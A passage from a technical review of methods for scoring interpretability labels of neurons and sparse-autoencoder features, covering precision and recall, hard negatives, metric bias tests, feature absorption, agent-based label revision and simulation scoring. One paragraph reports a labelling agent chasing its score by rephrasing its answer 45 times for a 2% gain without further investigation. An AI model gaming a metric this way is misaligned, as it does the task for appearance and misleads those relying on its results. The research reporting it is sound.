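| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Of the three metrics, only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above all the others. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, would too. It equals 2A/(2A+B+C), or 2·IoU/(1+IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

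A combined score doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. "Animal" has an IoU of 0.5, but so would a label that fitted half of the active images and nothing else. Someone who wants to repair the label needs both rates as well as the combined score.

### Rare features make broad labels look good

The pet neuron fires on half of its images, but SAE features fire far less often. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for each feature. At such low rates, a very bad label can get a nearly perfect score.

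Suppose a corpus contains a million texts and the "stop" feature fires on 100 of them. The label "the word 'stop'" fits 10,000 texts, including all 100 on which the feature is active:

| | Label fits | Label does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 100 | 0 |
| Feature silent | 9,900 | 990,000 |

Label recall is 100%, but label precision is only 1%, and F1 is 200/10,100, or about 0.02. Someone who relied on the label would expect the feature to fire on 10,000 texts and would be wrong about 9,900 of them.

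Suppose a tester draws 100 active texts and 100 random silent ones, and measures balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups. The label is right for all the active texts. It fits just under 1% of the silent texts, so the tester should expect about one mistake in that group and a balanced accuracy of about 99.5%. In 37% of such tests, none of the silent texts would contain "stop", and the label would score 100%.

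The tester could try to correct for the feature's rarity. If π is the share of texts on which the feature is active, r is label recall, and f is the share of silent texts that the label fits, then

$$\text{label precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

With π at 0.0001 and perfect recall, precision reaches 50% only if f is about 0.0001, meaning the label fits about one silent text in 10,000. A sample of 100 silent texts is far too small to measure such a rate. The estimated precision is 100% if the label fits none of them and 1% if it fits just one.

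The same arithmetic applies to errors by the person or model that judges whether a text fits the label. Suppose the label is perfect, but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the silent texts. Over the whole corpus, the judge would accept about 10,000 silent texts along with the 100 active ones, so the label's measured precision would be about 1%. Low measured precision is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's error rate.

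### Hard negatives

A better test uses hard negatives, which are silent texts that resemble the active ones. If the tester replaced the 100 random silent texts with 100 silent texts that contain "stop", the label would be wrong about all of them, and balanced accuracy would fall from 99.5% to 50%.

EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and proposes looking for harder ones among texts that activate features with similar decoder directions. But some of these texts may also activate the feature being tested, in which case they are not counterexamples. EleutherAI had not fully accounted for this overlap.

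Researchers can also write hard negatives themselves. Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature that fires on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The label "typos" was too broad, because the feature did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The feature also fired on correctly spelled code that divides by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow. The researchers settled on a label covering a broad variety of errors in code. They had not shown that the feature fires on all such errors, and they suspected that other features represent other kinds of error, so the label's precision remained unknown.

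Sometimes the corpus contains no hard negatives. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label, and the label will still get a perfect score on held-out texts from the same corpus. To find the mistake, someone has to write a text where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it.

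The same paper describes an informal attempt to measure how common such mistakes are. Language models converted some labels into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns for text. About half of the features had an F1 score of at least 0.995. The other half had labels with better recall than precision, to varying degrees. The true proportion of broad labels may well be higher, because a label that a model can turn into a search pattern is probably simpler than most.

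A score based on hard negatives depends on how hard they are, so it does not estimate the label's precision in ordinary text. To estimate that, a researcher would randomly sample texts that fit the label and count how many activate the unit. A simple text search can find the texts that fit "the word 'stop'". For a label like "sarcasm", a person or a model would first have to read a very large number of texts to find the ones that fit.

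### Which metrics respond to a worse label

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find which metrics are biased towards broad or narrow labels. Both start from a unit and a list of the inputs that fit its correct label. The Missing Labels test removes each input from the list with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random other inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good metric should give the altered list a lower score than the original.

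They applied the tests to 18 metrics, using real units from vision and language models as well as simulated units that matched their labels exactly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every version of the tests. Five metrics passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. For the real units, the score fell this often:

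| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | No |

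Most of the failures, like the misleading score for "stop", occur because the metrics work poorly for rare units. If a unit is active on a share γ of inputs and has a perfect label, broadening the label to fit twice as many inputs lowers precision and IoU from 1 to ½ and F1 to ⅔, however rare the unit is. Accuracy falls by only γ, because the extra inputs are a small share of the total when the unit is rare. Balanced accuracy falls by γ/(2(1−γ)), which is 0.056 for a unit active on 10% of inputs but only 0.00005 for one active on 0.01%.

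Correlation passes because it depends on both rates. When the unit and the label are both rare yes-or-no properties, their correlation is approximately

$$\sqrt{\text{label recall}\times\text{label precision}}$$

Halving either precision or recall lowers a perfect correlation to about 0.71. The label "the word 'stop'" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, so its correlation over the whole corpus is about 0.1.

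Top-and-random sampling removes this advantage. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, half of the inputs come from the most active 0.2% and the other half are random. Suppose a tester draws 25 active texts for the "stop" feature and 25 random ones. There is a 78% chance that none of the random texts contains "stop". In that case, if the tester records only whether the feature is active, the correlation is 1. This probably helps explain why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels that had scored very well with top-and-random sampling. Weighting each sampled text by the number of texts it represents would correct the bias, but 25 random texts would still be too few to estimate such a small error rate.

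Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the Extra Labels test on 1,000 neurons of an image classifier, using broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, because errors in real labels do not add inputs at random. The same metrics passed, and recall again never fell. Balanced accuracy detected the error considerably more often, with its score falling for 65% of neurons instead of 0%. A real broader category may contain far more than twice as many images as the original, which would make the error easier to detect.

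The researchers also compared the metrics on units whose function they already knew, such as the neurons in the last layer of a classifier, each of which stands for one class. They used each metric to score every pair of a neuron and a candidate label, then measured how consistently it ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84. With top-and-random sampling, correlation fell to 0.66, slightly below recall at 0.67.

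Precision scored 0.80 here, almost as high as F1 and IoU at 0.81, even though precision fails the Missing Labels test. Many of the incorrect labels probably had nothing to do with the neuron, and such labels can score low even on a biased metric. F1 and IoU also lose information by treating each activation as either active or silent. The ranking may not hold for other units, since neurons in the last layer could differ systematically from those in the middle of a network.

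Passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Cosine similarity passes both, but it is sensitive to constant shifts in activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons, its ranking score fell below 0.05, while the scores of all the other metrics stayed the same. Such a shift has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average first. The tests also don't check the quality of the data, so a correlation over unrepresentative texts, or with an unreliable judge, can still be misleading.

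### Measuring both errors over a whole corpus

To calculate label precision exactly, a researcher has to know for every text or token whether the label fits. Bricken and colleagues made this possible by choosing features for which a simple calculation can give the answer. For a string s and a context such as Arabic script, they estimated

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive if the string is more likely in that context than in the dataset as a whole. Arabic script suits this method because its characters occupy fixed blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The calculation serves as a proxy for a human judge and costs so little that the researchers could apply it to 40 million tokens. This avoids the sampling problem. At a base rate of 0.13%, a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain only one or two in Arabic script.

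The recall figures for A/1/3450 come from this proxy. Researchers can also use it to find the opposite error by looking up Arabic-script tokens on which the feature does not activate. Over the 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy was 0.74. Bricken and colleagues describe this as a joint measure of specificity and sensitivity that also accounts for activation strength. The correlation alone does not show which of the two errors is larger.

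Low label precision can come from the feature rather than the label. When A/1/3450 doesn't fire on "al-" and another feature fires instead, one could say either that the label is too broad or that the feature has gaps. The distinction matters because a better explainer can fix a careless label but cannot make a feature fire more consistently. Tian and colleagues leave labels out of their measure for this reason.

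Proxies are sometimes wrong too. The proxy for DNA treats sequences as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, although the DNA feature, A/1/2937, fires on them. These cases are wrongly counted as errors by the feature, so the reported correlation of 0.8 probably understates how well the label fits.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to analyse, and that a proxy for something like text about fantasy games would be difficult to define. Templeton and colleagues faced this problem with the more abstract features of Claude 3 Sonnet. They could measure label recall by having a language model grade active texts, but label precision was harder to measure because it is hard to generate texts about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate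 Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The feature fired strongly on all of them and had the highest average activation of any feature. But an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is a very easy case, so this result is little evidence that the feature also fires on passing or indirect references.

### Reporting different failures separately

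FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, handles abstract labels by having a language model write and rate texts. It reports four scores instead of combining everything into one:

- **Clarity** compares texts that a model writes from the label with random texts from a natural dataset. It is high if the written texts activate the unit more strongly.
- **Responsiveness** uses only natural texts. A model rates how clearly each one expresses the label, and the score is high if the texts that fit have stronger activations than those that do not.
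- **Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether the strongest activations are exclusive to texts that fit.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Purity is an average precision, a measure from research on search engines. The texts are ranked by activation, and at each text that fits the label, one calculates the share of texts up to that point that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. It is 1 if the fitting texts are in positions 1, 2 and 3, and ½ if they are in positions 2, 4 and 6, since each share is then ½. "Precision" here describes the unit as a detector of the concept, so purity mainly tracks label recall, not label precision.

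Puri and colleagues show how different combinations of scores point to different problems:

| Problem | Scores |
|---|---|
| The label omits a detail that the feature needs ("belt" for "under someone's belt") | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity |
| The feature fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words | Lower clarity and purity |
| The label gives the main meaning of a polysemantic feature | Low purity |
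| The label is much too broad | Low responsiveness and purity |

A single score would not distinguish these cases. Simulation scores compare the activations predicted from a label with the real ones. Among labels for neurons in a Llama model, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

Broad labels for rare features can still get high purity. For each unit, FADE rates the 50 natural texts with the strongest activations and 450 others spread over four bands of the activation ranking. For the invented "stop" feature, the sample would contain 50 active texts, all of which fit the label, and about 450 silent ones, four or five of which contain "stop". Purity would be about 0.93, although label precision is 1%. Clarity should be low, because few of the sentences a model writes about "stop" would contain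 "don't stop" or "won't stop".

Real features show a similar pattern. With labels from the same pipeline, SAE features for Gemma 2 2b had lower average clarity than the model's neurons (0.57 against 0.67) but higher responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61). Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The labels for these features were close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce activating texts. Clarity was lower still, at 0.46, in an SAE with four times as many features. The researchers suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe exactly.

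The ratings are also a source of error. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini as the judge, which is cheaper than GPT-4o. It agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept, 79% of those rated as clearly expressing it, and only 45% of those rated as partially expressing it. FADE discards any text that the judge rates as partially expressing the concept, which makes the scores more reliable but also removes many of the borderline texts that would show whether a unit fires weakly on related ideas.

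## Testing a label on newly written texts

Researchers often test a label on newly written texts, because activating texts cannot show where a feature fails to fire and the rest of the corpus may contain few texts that fit the label. For the label "flowers", a person or a language model can quickly write ten sentences about different flowers, and a researcher can check whether the feature fires on them. The writer can also produce near misses, such as sentences about leaves or vegetables, on which the feature should not fire. Huang, Geiger and colleagues' tests and FADE's clarity score both use newly written sentences.

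Among sentences written to fit the label, the share that activate the unit is an estimate of the label's precision, but only for the kinds of sentences the writer thinks of. It also doesn't show whether a failure comes from the label or the feature.

### A wrong label or a feature with gaps

Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly give an example of such a failure in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A "flower" feature might fire on descriptions of one kind of flower but not another, and they often saw mismatches like this in practice. Suppose the feature fires on roses but not on tulips. The label may be imprecise. If the feature responds to romantic gifts, for example, a more precise label would correctly predict that it doesn't fire on tulips. Or the feature may respond to almost every kind of flower but not to tulips, for no reason that a short phrase could express.

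If a feature doesn't fire on texts written from its label, the label may be wrong, or the feature may have gaps, meaning it doesn't fire on every text that fits its concept. To distinguish these cases, Tian and colleagues give a language model the feature's activating examples instead of a label and ask for new texts that resemble them. If the feature fires on these texts but not on those written from its label, the label is probably wrong. If it fires on neither, the feature probably has gaps.

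### How often features fire on look-alikes

Tian and colleagues measure a feature's sensitivity in four steps:

1. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 excerpts on which the feature fires, each with ten tokens on either side of the active one. Ten excerpts have the strongest activations. The other five are a random sample that favours stronger activations.
2. They mark the active tokens and give the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt asks for new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
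3. They run ten new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. They divide the number of texts that activate the feature by ten.

In early trials they also included an automatically written label in the prompt, and the resulting texts activated the feature less often. They attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a label to predict where the feature fires, and a label with a score of at least 0.9 would normally pass. Of the 1,347 features that scored this high, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne wrongly cite the paper as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features.

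Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance can't explain why 82 of the 1,347 features fired on five or fewer. A feature that fires on 90% of look-alikes has a 0.16% probability of scoring that low, so if all the features were that reliable, we would expect about two such scores. Bad writing doesn't explain the low scores either, since people who didn't know where the texts came from rated the failed ones almost as close to the examples as real activating texts. Copying would have inflated the scores, but the writer didn't simply copy the examples. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example in 3.1% of comparisons, slightly less than the 3.7% for two real examples.

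The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24. Noise in the interpretability score partly explains this, since many features with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores looked interpretable when Tian and colleagues read their examples. Still, a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature will fire on new texts of the same kind.

Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven types of SAE they tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of wide SAEs.

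These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 activating excerpts in the 2 million tokens, or that stopped firing on more than 10% of its own excerpts once the surrounding text was cut away. The two filters removed 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. The decline persisted when they changed the 10% threshold, and when they reweighted features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. But the results still describe only fairly common features that need little context, which make up about a fifth of the total in the widest SAEs.

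### Why a feature misses part of its concept

One known cause is feature absorption, described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). It occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The pig feature then represents both concepts, and the mammal feature does not fire on a text about pigs. This happens because SAE training penalises total activation, which is lower when only one of the two features fires.

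Suppose the model represents "mammal" and "pig" as perpendicular directions **m** and **p**, each of length 1, so that a text about pigs produces the state **m** + **p**. Two separate features reconstruct this state exactly with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (**m** + **p**)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the single feature because its total activation is lower, and the mammal feature becomes a feature for mammals other than pigs. Chanin and colleagues observed this pattern in a toy model with four known concepts and proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in such a setup.

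In real SAEs the gaps can look arbitrary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on only 95% of the tokens beginning with S. The label describes the concept correctly, and no better short label exists.

Such gaps are easy to miss. If a tester picks ten S-words at random, there is a 60% chance that the feature fires on all of them. Look-alikes are even less likely to reveal the gap, because the writer works from activating examples, which contain no absorbed words. Tian and colleagues' scores may therefore be too high for features with absorption. A more reliable check is to test each subcategory (pigs, dogs, whales and so on) and record which other features fire when the mammal feature does not. If a pig feature fires on exactly those texts, absorption is the likely cause.

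In some SAEs, features can also stop firing on reworded text because of how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE scores every feature on each token, keeps the *k* highest and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change in wording can remove a feature that was just above the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase, using small SAEs trained on GPT-2 and focusing on features active on 0.5% to 5% of the data. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average rate at which these features stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497, whereas making the SAE four times wider hardly changed it. With a larger *k*, the scores on either side of the cutoff are closer together, so small changes more often reverse their order. The features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those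 furthest above it 0.6%.

Not every dropout is a fault, because a paraphrase may remove the word that a feature tracks. It is also unclear how *k* affects sensitivity, since Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend in much larger SAEs, where sensitivity was higher when more features were active at once. The two experiments differ in their models, their features and how closely the new text follows the original, any of which could explain the disagreement. Huang, Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem in their own SAEs by changing the training so that features active on a text keep their rank on its paraphrase. This raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

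### Changing one thing at a time

A text that doesn't activate a feature is more informative if a nearly identical text does, because the cause must then lie in the difference between them. Anthropic's contrastive test applies this idea to a list of concepts that includes photosynthesis, sarcasm and unbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. The test uses features that activate on only one of the two sentences. Another language model, the judge, reads examples of texts that activate the feature and predicts which sentence also activates it, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

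The judge is given examples but no label, so a badly worded label cannot cause a mistake. If the judge fails, either the feature doesn't follow a recognisable pattern or the judge has misread the examples. Anthropic used the test to compare SAEs, but researchers could also use it to check labels by running it twice, once with the examples and once with only the label. If the judge succeeds with the examples but fails with the label, the label omits something that the examples show.

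Changing only one concept in a text is difficult. Removing the sarcasm from a sentence, for example, also changes its words, and the feature may respond to those. Serbian allows a much cleaner comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its wording and meaning the same.

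Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian, and ran them through Google's Gemma 3 27B. The study used features that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described a topic rather than a language or a writing style. Such a label implies that the feature should also fire on the Serbian version. This table shows how often it did not:

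| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features stayed inactive on unrelated sentences 77% to 97% of the time, so they respond to something about the content. But at layer 53 they failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on an English paraphrase (30.1% on average against 7.3%). A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" activated on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

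The fourfold gap probably overstates the difference between languages. Karne selected features that fired on the English and Russian versions of each sentence, which favours those languages. The comparison between scripts is stronger evidence, because Russian uses Cyrillic and the selection should, if anything, favour Serbian Cyrillic. Yet the features failed to fire on Serbian Cyrillic 1.02 times as often as on Serbian Latin at layer 16, and 1.35 times as often at layer 53. Karne suspects that the training data contained little Serbian Cyrillic.

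Karne recorded activations only on the last token of each sentence, so all of these figures count a feature that fired earlier as a miss. The model also splits Cyrillic text into more tokens than Latin text, so the last token may be a different piece of a word in each script. Karne found that the difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in how many active features the two scripts shared, but this check didn't cover the misses themselves.

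### Revising a label after a failed test

What to do about a failed test depends on what the failures have in common:

| Result | Revision |
|---|---|
| Texts that fit the label leave the unit silent, and they share some property | Narrow the label to exclude that property |
| Texts outside the label activate the unit and resemble its other examples | Broaden the label |
| Texts outside the label activate the unit and resemble one another, but not its other examples | Use an either-or label |
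| Texts that fit the label leave the unit silent, but they share nothing | Keep the label and report how often the unit fires |
| No description predicts which texts activate the unit | Withdraw the label |

Several recent systems automate these revisions with agents, which are language models that run experiments and use the results to choose the next step. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent starts with four possible labels for a feature. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is correct, then measures the activation. Based on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tests the same label on a different text.

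One feature had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". Another feature was about locks that coordinate programs running in parallel. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it, and the final label excludes everyday uses of the word. Tests can also show that a label is too narrow. If someone labels EleutherAI's feature "'stop' after 'don't'" and the near miss "won't stop" activates it, the label should include "won't" too.

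The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests a label by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. One original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but omitted the most important condition, that the text is in informal French. The revised labels included this condition. For another feature, the label "coding snippets and equations" and a label about medical research did about equally well. The agent reported both and flagged the feature as polysemantic.

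Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with labels from the public database Neuronpedia on 120 features from three models. On average, the share of newly written texts that activated the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the accuracy of predictions about existing texts rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain on new texts makes sense, since the agent revises its labels until texts written from them activate the feature.

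Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original label against its revisions on seven metrics. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they seem, because each original had up to four revisions. With four revisions, all as good as the original, one of them would come first 80% of the time by chance. The individual cases, such as the French feature, are better evidence that revision can help.

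Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, report the highest scores. Their agent writes texts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If *A* is the share of the former that activate it and *B* is the share of the latter that leave it silent, the input score is

$$S=\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

On 100 features, the agent's labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. The agent's first attempts already scored 82.1%, so revision explains only part of this lead. The agent also uses the same scores to pick the best of up to ten rounds, so some of the improvement may come from picking a round that scored well by chance.

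All three systems can give a perfect score to a label that is too narrow if the test texts come from that label. Near misses can reveal the problem, but only if the agent happens to write one that activates the feature, such as "won't stop", and then responds correctly. When near misses activate a feature, Liu and colleagues' agent adds exclusions to the label and writes harder near misses. But if the feature really does fire on those texts, the label should include them. To check for missing cases, a researcher still needs a sample of real texts on which the feature fires.

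Parkhamchuk and Payne found no overall gain from a similar agent. They had read 50 labels from EleutherAI's standard pipeline and judged 19 inadequate, seven of them because they were too broad or too narrow. Their agent could write positive examples, near misses, contrastive pairs and texts designed to break its own hypothesis. They scored each label on how well it predicted activations on existing texts, and the agent averaged 81.6% on 27 features, compared with 83.8% for the standard pipeline. The boundaries that the agent discovered counted for little under this scoring, and it responded by pursuing the score. In one run it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times for a 2% improvement without investigating further.

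Cost is another obstacle. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so running it on a million features would cost at least $390,000, compared with about $200 for a single pass by a language model. Agents are therefore more practical for the few features a researcher intends to rely on.

### When the written texts are at fault

All of these tests assume that the written texts are fair examples of the concept, but the texts may be unnatural or incomplete. Some of the texts that Tian and colleagues generated, for example, reach the word that should activate the feature unnaturally early. They found that five or fewer tokens came before that word in about 30% of the texts, and that these texts failed more often. Features that need some context may have had too little, which may explain three of the eight features with high interpretability scores and a sensitivity of zero.

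Better instructions can help. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) requires sentences of 15 to 30 words in natural, grammatical English, with subjects and phrasing varied to cover different aspects of the pattern. These requirements suit most topics, but they would be wrong for a feature that fires on misspellings, program code or French. One can also start from real sentences and change as little as possible, as Karne did with scripts.

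Incomplete coverage is harder to fix, because the writer may not think of the texts on which the feature fails. Liu and colleagues' agent can search more systematically by inserting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___". This search found activating tokens that were absent from the available corpus examples. Labels that started from the search scored 88.5% after revision, slightly below the 91.4% for labels that started from corpus examples. Short templates cannot reveal everything about a feature that depends on a longer passage, but the agent can add context when a result suggests that context matters.

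Another remedy is to have a language model find the concept in real text instead of writing new text about it. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to each of four concepts from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They then checked whether the corresponding feature fired anywhere in each snippet rated 9 or 10 out of 10. Recognising a concept is easier than imagining all the ways it can occur, and real snippets contain those ways in realistic proportions. However, too few of the 160,000 snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test its feature.

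The features for the other three concepts (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions) failed to fire on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature, for example, did not fire on a passage about how scar tissue blocks the growth of nerve fibres, which Claude had rated 10. This result is consistent with Tian and colleagues' much higher averages, because look-alikes stay close to what a feature already fires on, while the label "brain sciences" covers many kinds of text unlike any of the feature's activating examples.

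Turner and colleagues found other features that fired on some of the missed passages, including one that tends to fire very close to the word "brain". They suggest that several features may each cover part of a broad concept. In that case the features need narrower labels, and someone who wants to detect every discussion of neuroscience has to monitor the whole group. But the groups they examined still missed some clear instances, and they could not rule out that the SAE had failed to capture some of the information the model represents.

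## Simulation scoring, which predicts activation token by token

Most of the tests so far check only whether a unit fires. Simulation scoring also tests how strongly it fires, and on which tokens. A language model called the simulator uses the label to predict the unit's activation on every token of a text. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI devised the method in 2023 to score the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

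### How a language model predicts activations

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team produced labels for GPT-2's neurons. The team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token, listing each token followed by its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short label.

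To test the label, the team also used GPT-4 as the simulator, on excerpts that hadn't been used to write the label. The prompt describes each neuron as responding to a particular thing in a short document, with activations that range from 0 to 10 and are mostly 0. It also includes the labels and activations of a few other neurons as examples. Real activations have no fixed maximum, so the team rescaled those in the examples to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

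The simulator doesn't have to write out its predictions. The prompt lists the tokens of the new excerpt, each followed by the placeholder "unknown". At each placeholder, the researchers look up the probability that the simulator would have assigned to each number from 0 to 10. They ignore every other possible continuation and take the average:

$$s=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{10}p_k}$$

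The simulator can predict activations for a whole excerpt in one pass, with each token's prediction being the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 60%, 5 a probability of 30% and 10 a probability of 10%, the predicted activation is 2.5. A simulator that gives 2 and 3 equal probability also predicts 2.5, so the average doesn't distinguish a weak activation from uncertainty about whether the neuron fires at all.

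### From predictions to a score

The predictions are on the simulator's scale, so a 7 doesn't correspond to any particular activation of the neuron. Converting one scale to the other is called calibration. The Pearson correlation makes it unnecessary, because it stays the same if all the predictions are doubled or have a constant added to them. For true activations aᵢ with mean ā, and predictions sᵢ with mean s̄, it is

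$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

With the best linear calibration, the predictions account for r² of the variance in the true activations. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

The sums run over the tokens of all the test excerpts pooled together, so excerpts in which the neuron never activates also count. The correlation within such an excerpt is undefined, but in the pooled data any activation wrongly predicted there lowers the score.

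Here is an invented example with eight tokens and the predictions from two labels:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from label A | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Predicted from label B | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.61 |

For label A, the means are 1.75 and 1.5, the numerator is 35, and the sums of squares are 75.5 and 44. The correlation is 35/√(75.5 × 44), or about 0.61.

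With label A, the simulator misses the activation of 6 completely and predicts weak activations on two tokens where the feature is inactive. With label B, it predicts both real activations exactly but also predicts strong activations on the same two inactive tokens. The labels get the same score, although someone repairing them would probably need to broaden A and narrow B. The score for A also doesn't show which of its errors is worse. Correcting the missed activation would raise it to 0.92, while removing the two false activations would raise it only to 0.77.

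### The scores for GPT-2 XL

Most of the 307,200 labels scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI took a score this high to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, and said that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

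According to the summary in Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), simulation scores were lower for neurons in later layers and fell sharply for neurons in larger models. Scores rose slowly as explainers became more capable. Larger simulators also predicted activations better, but still not as well as people did.

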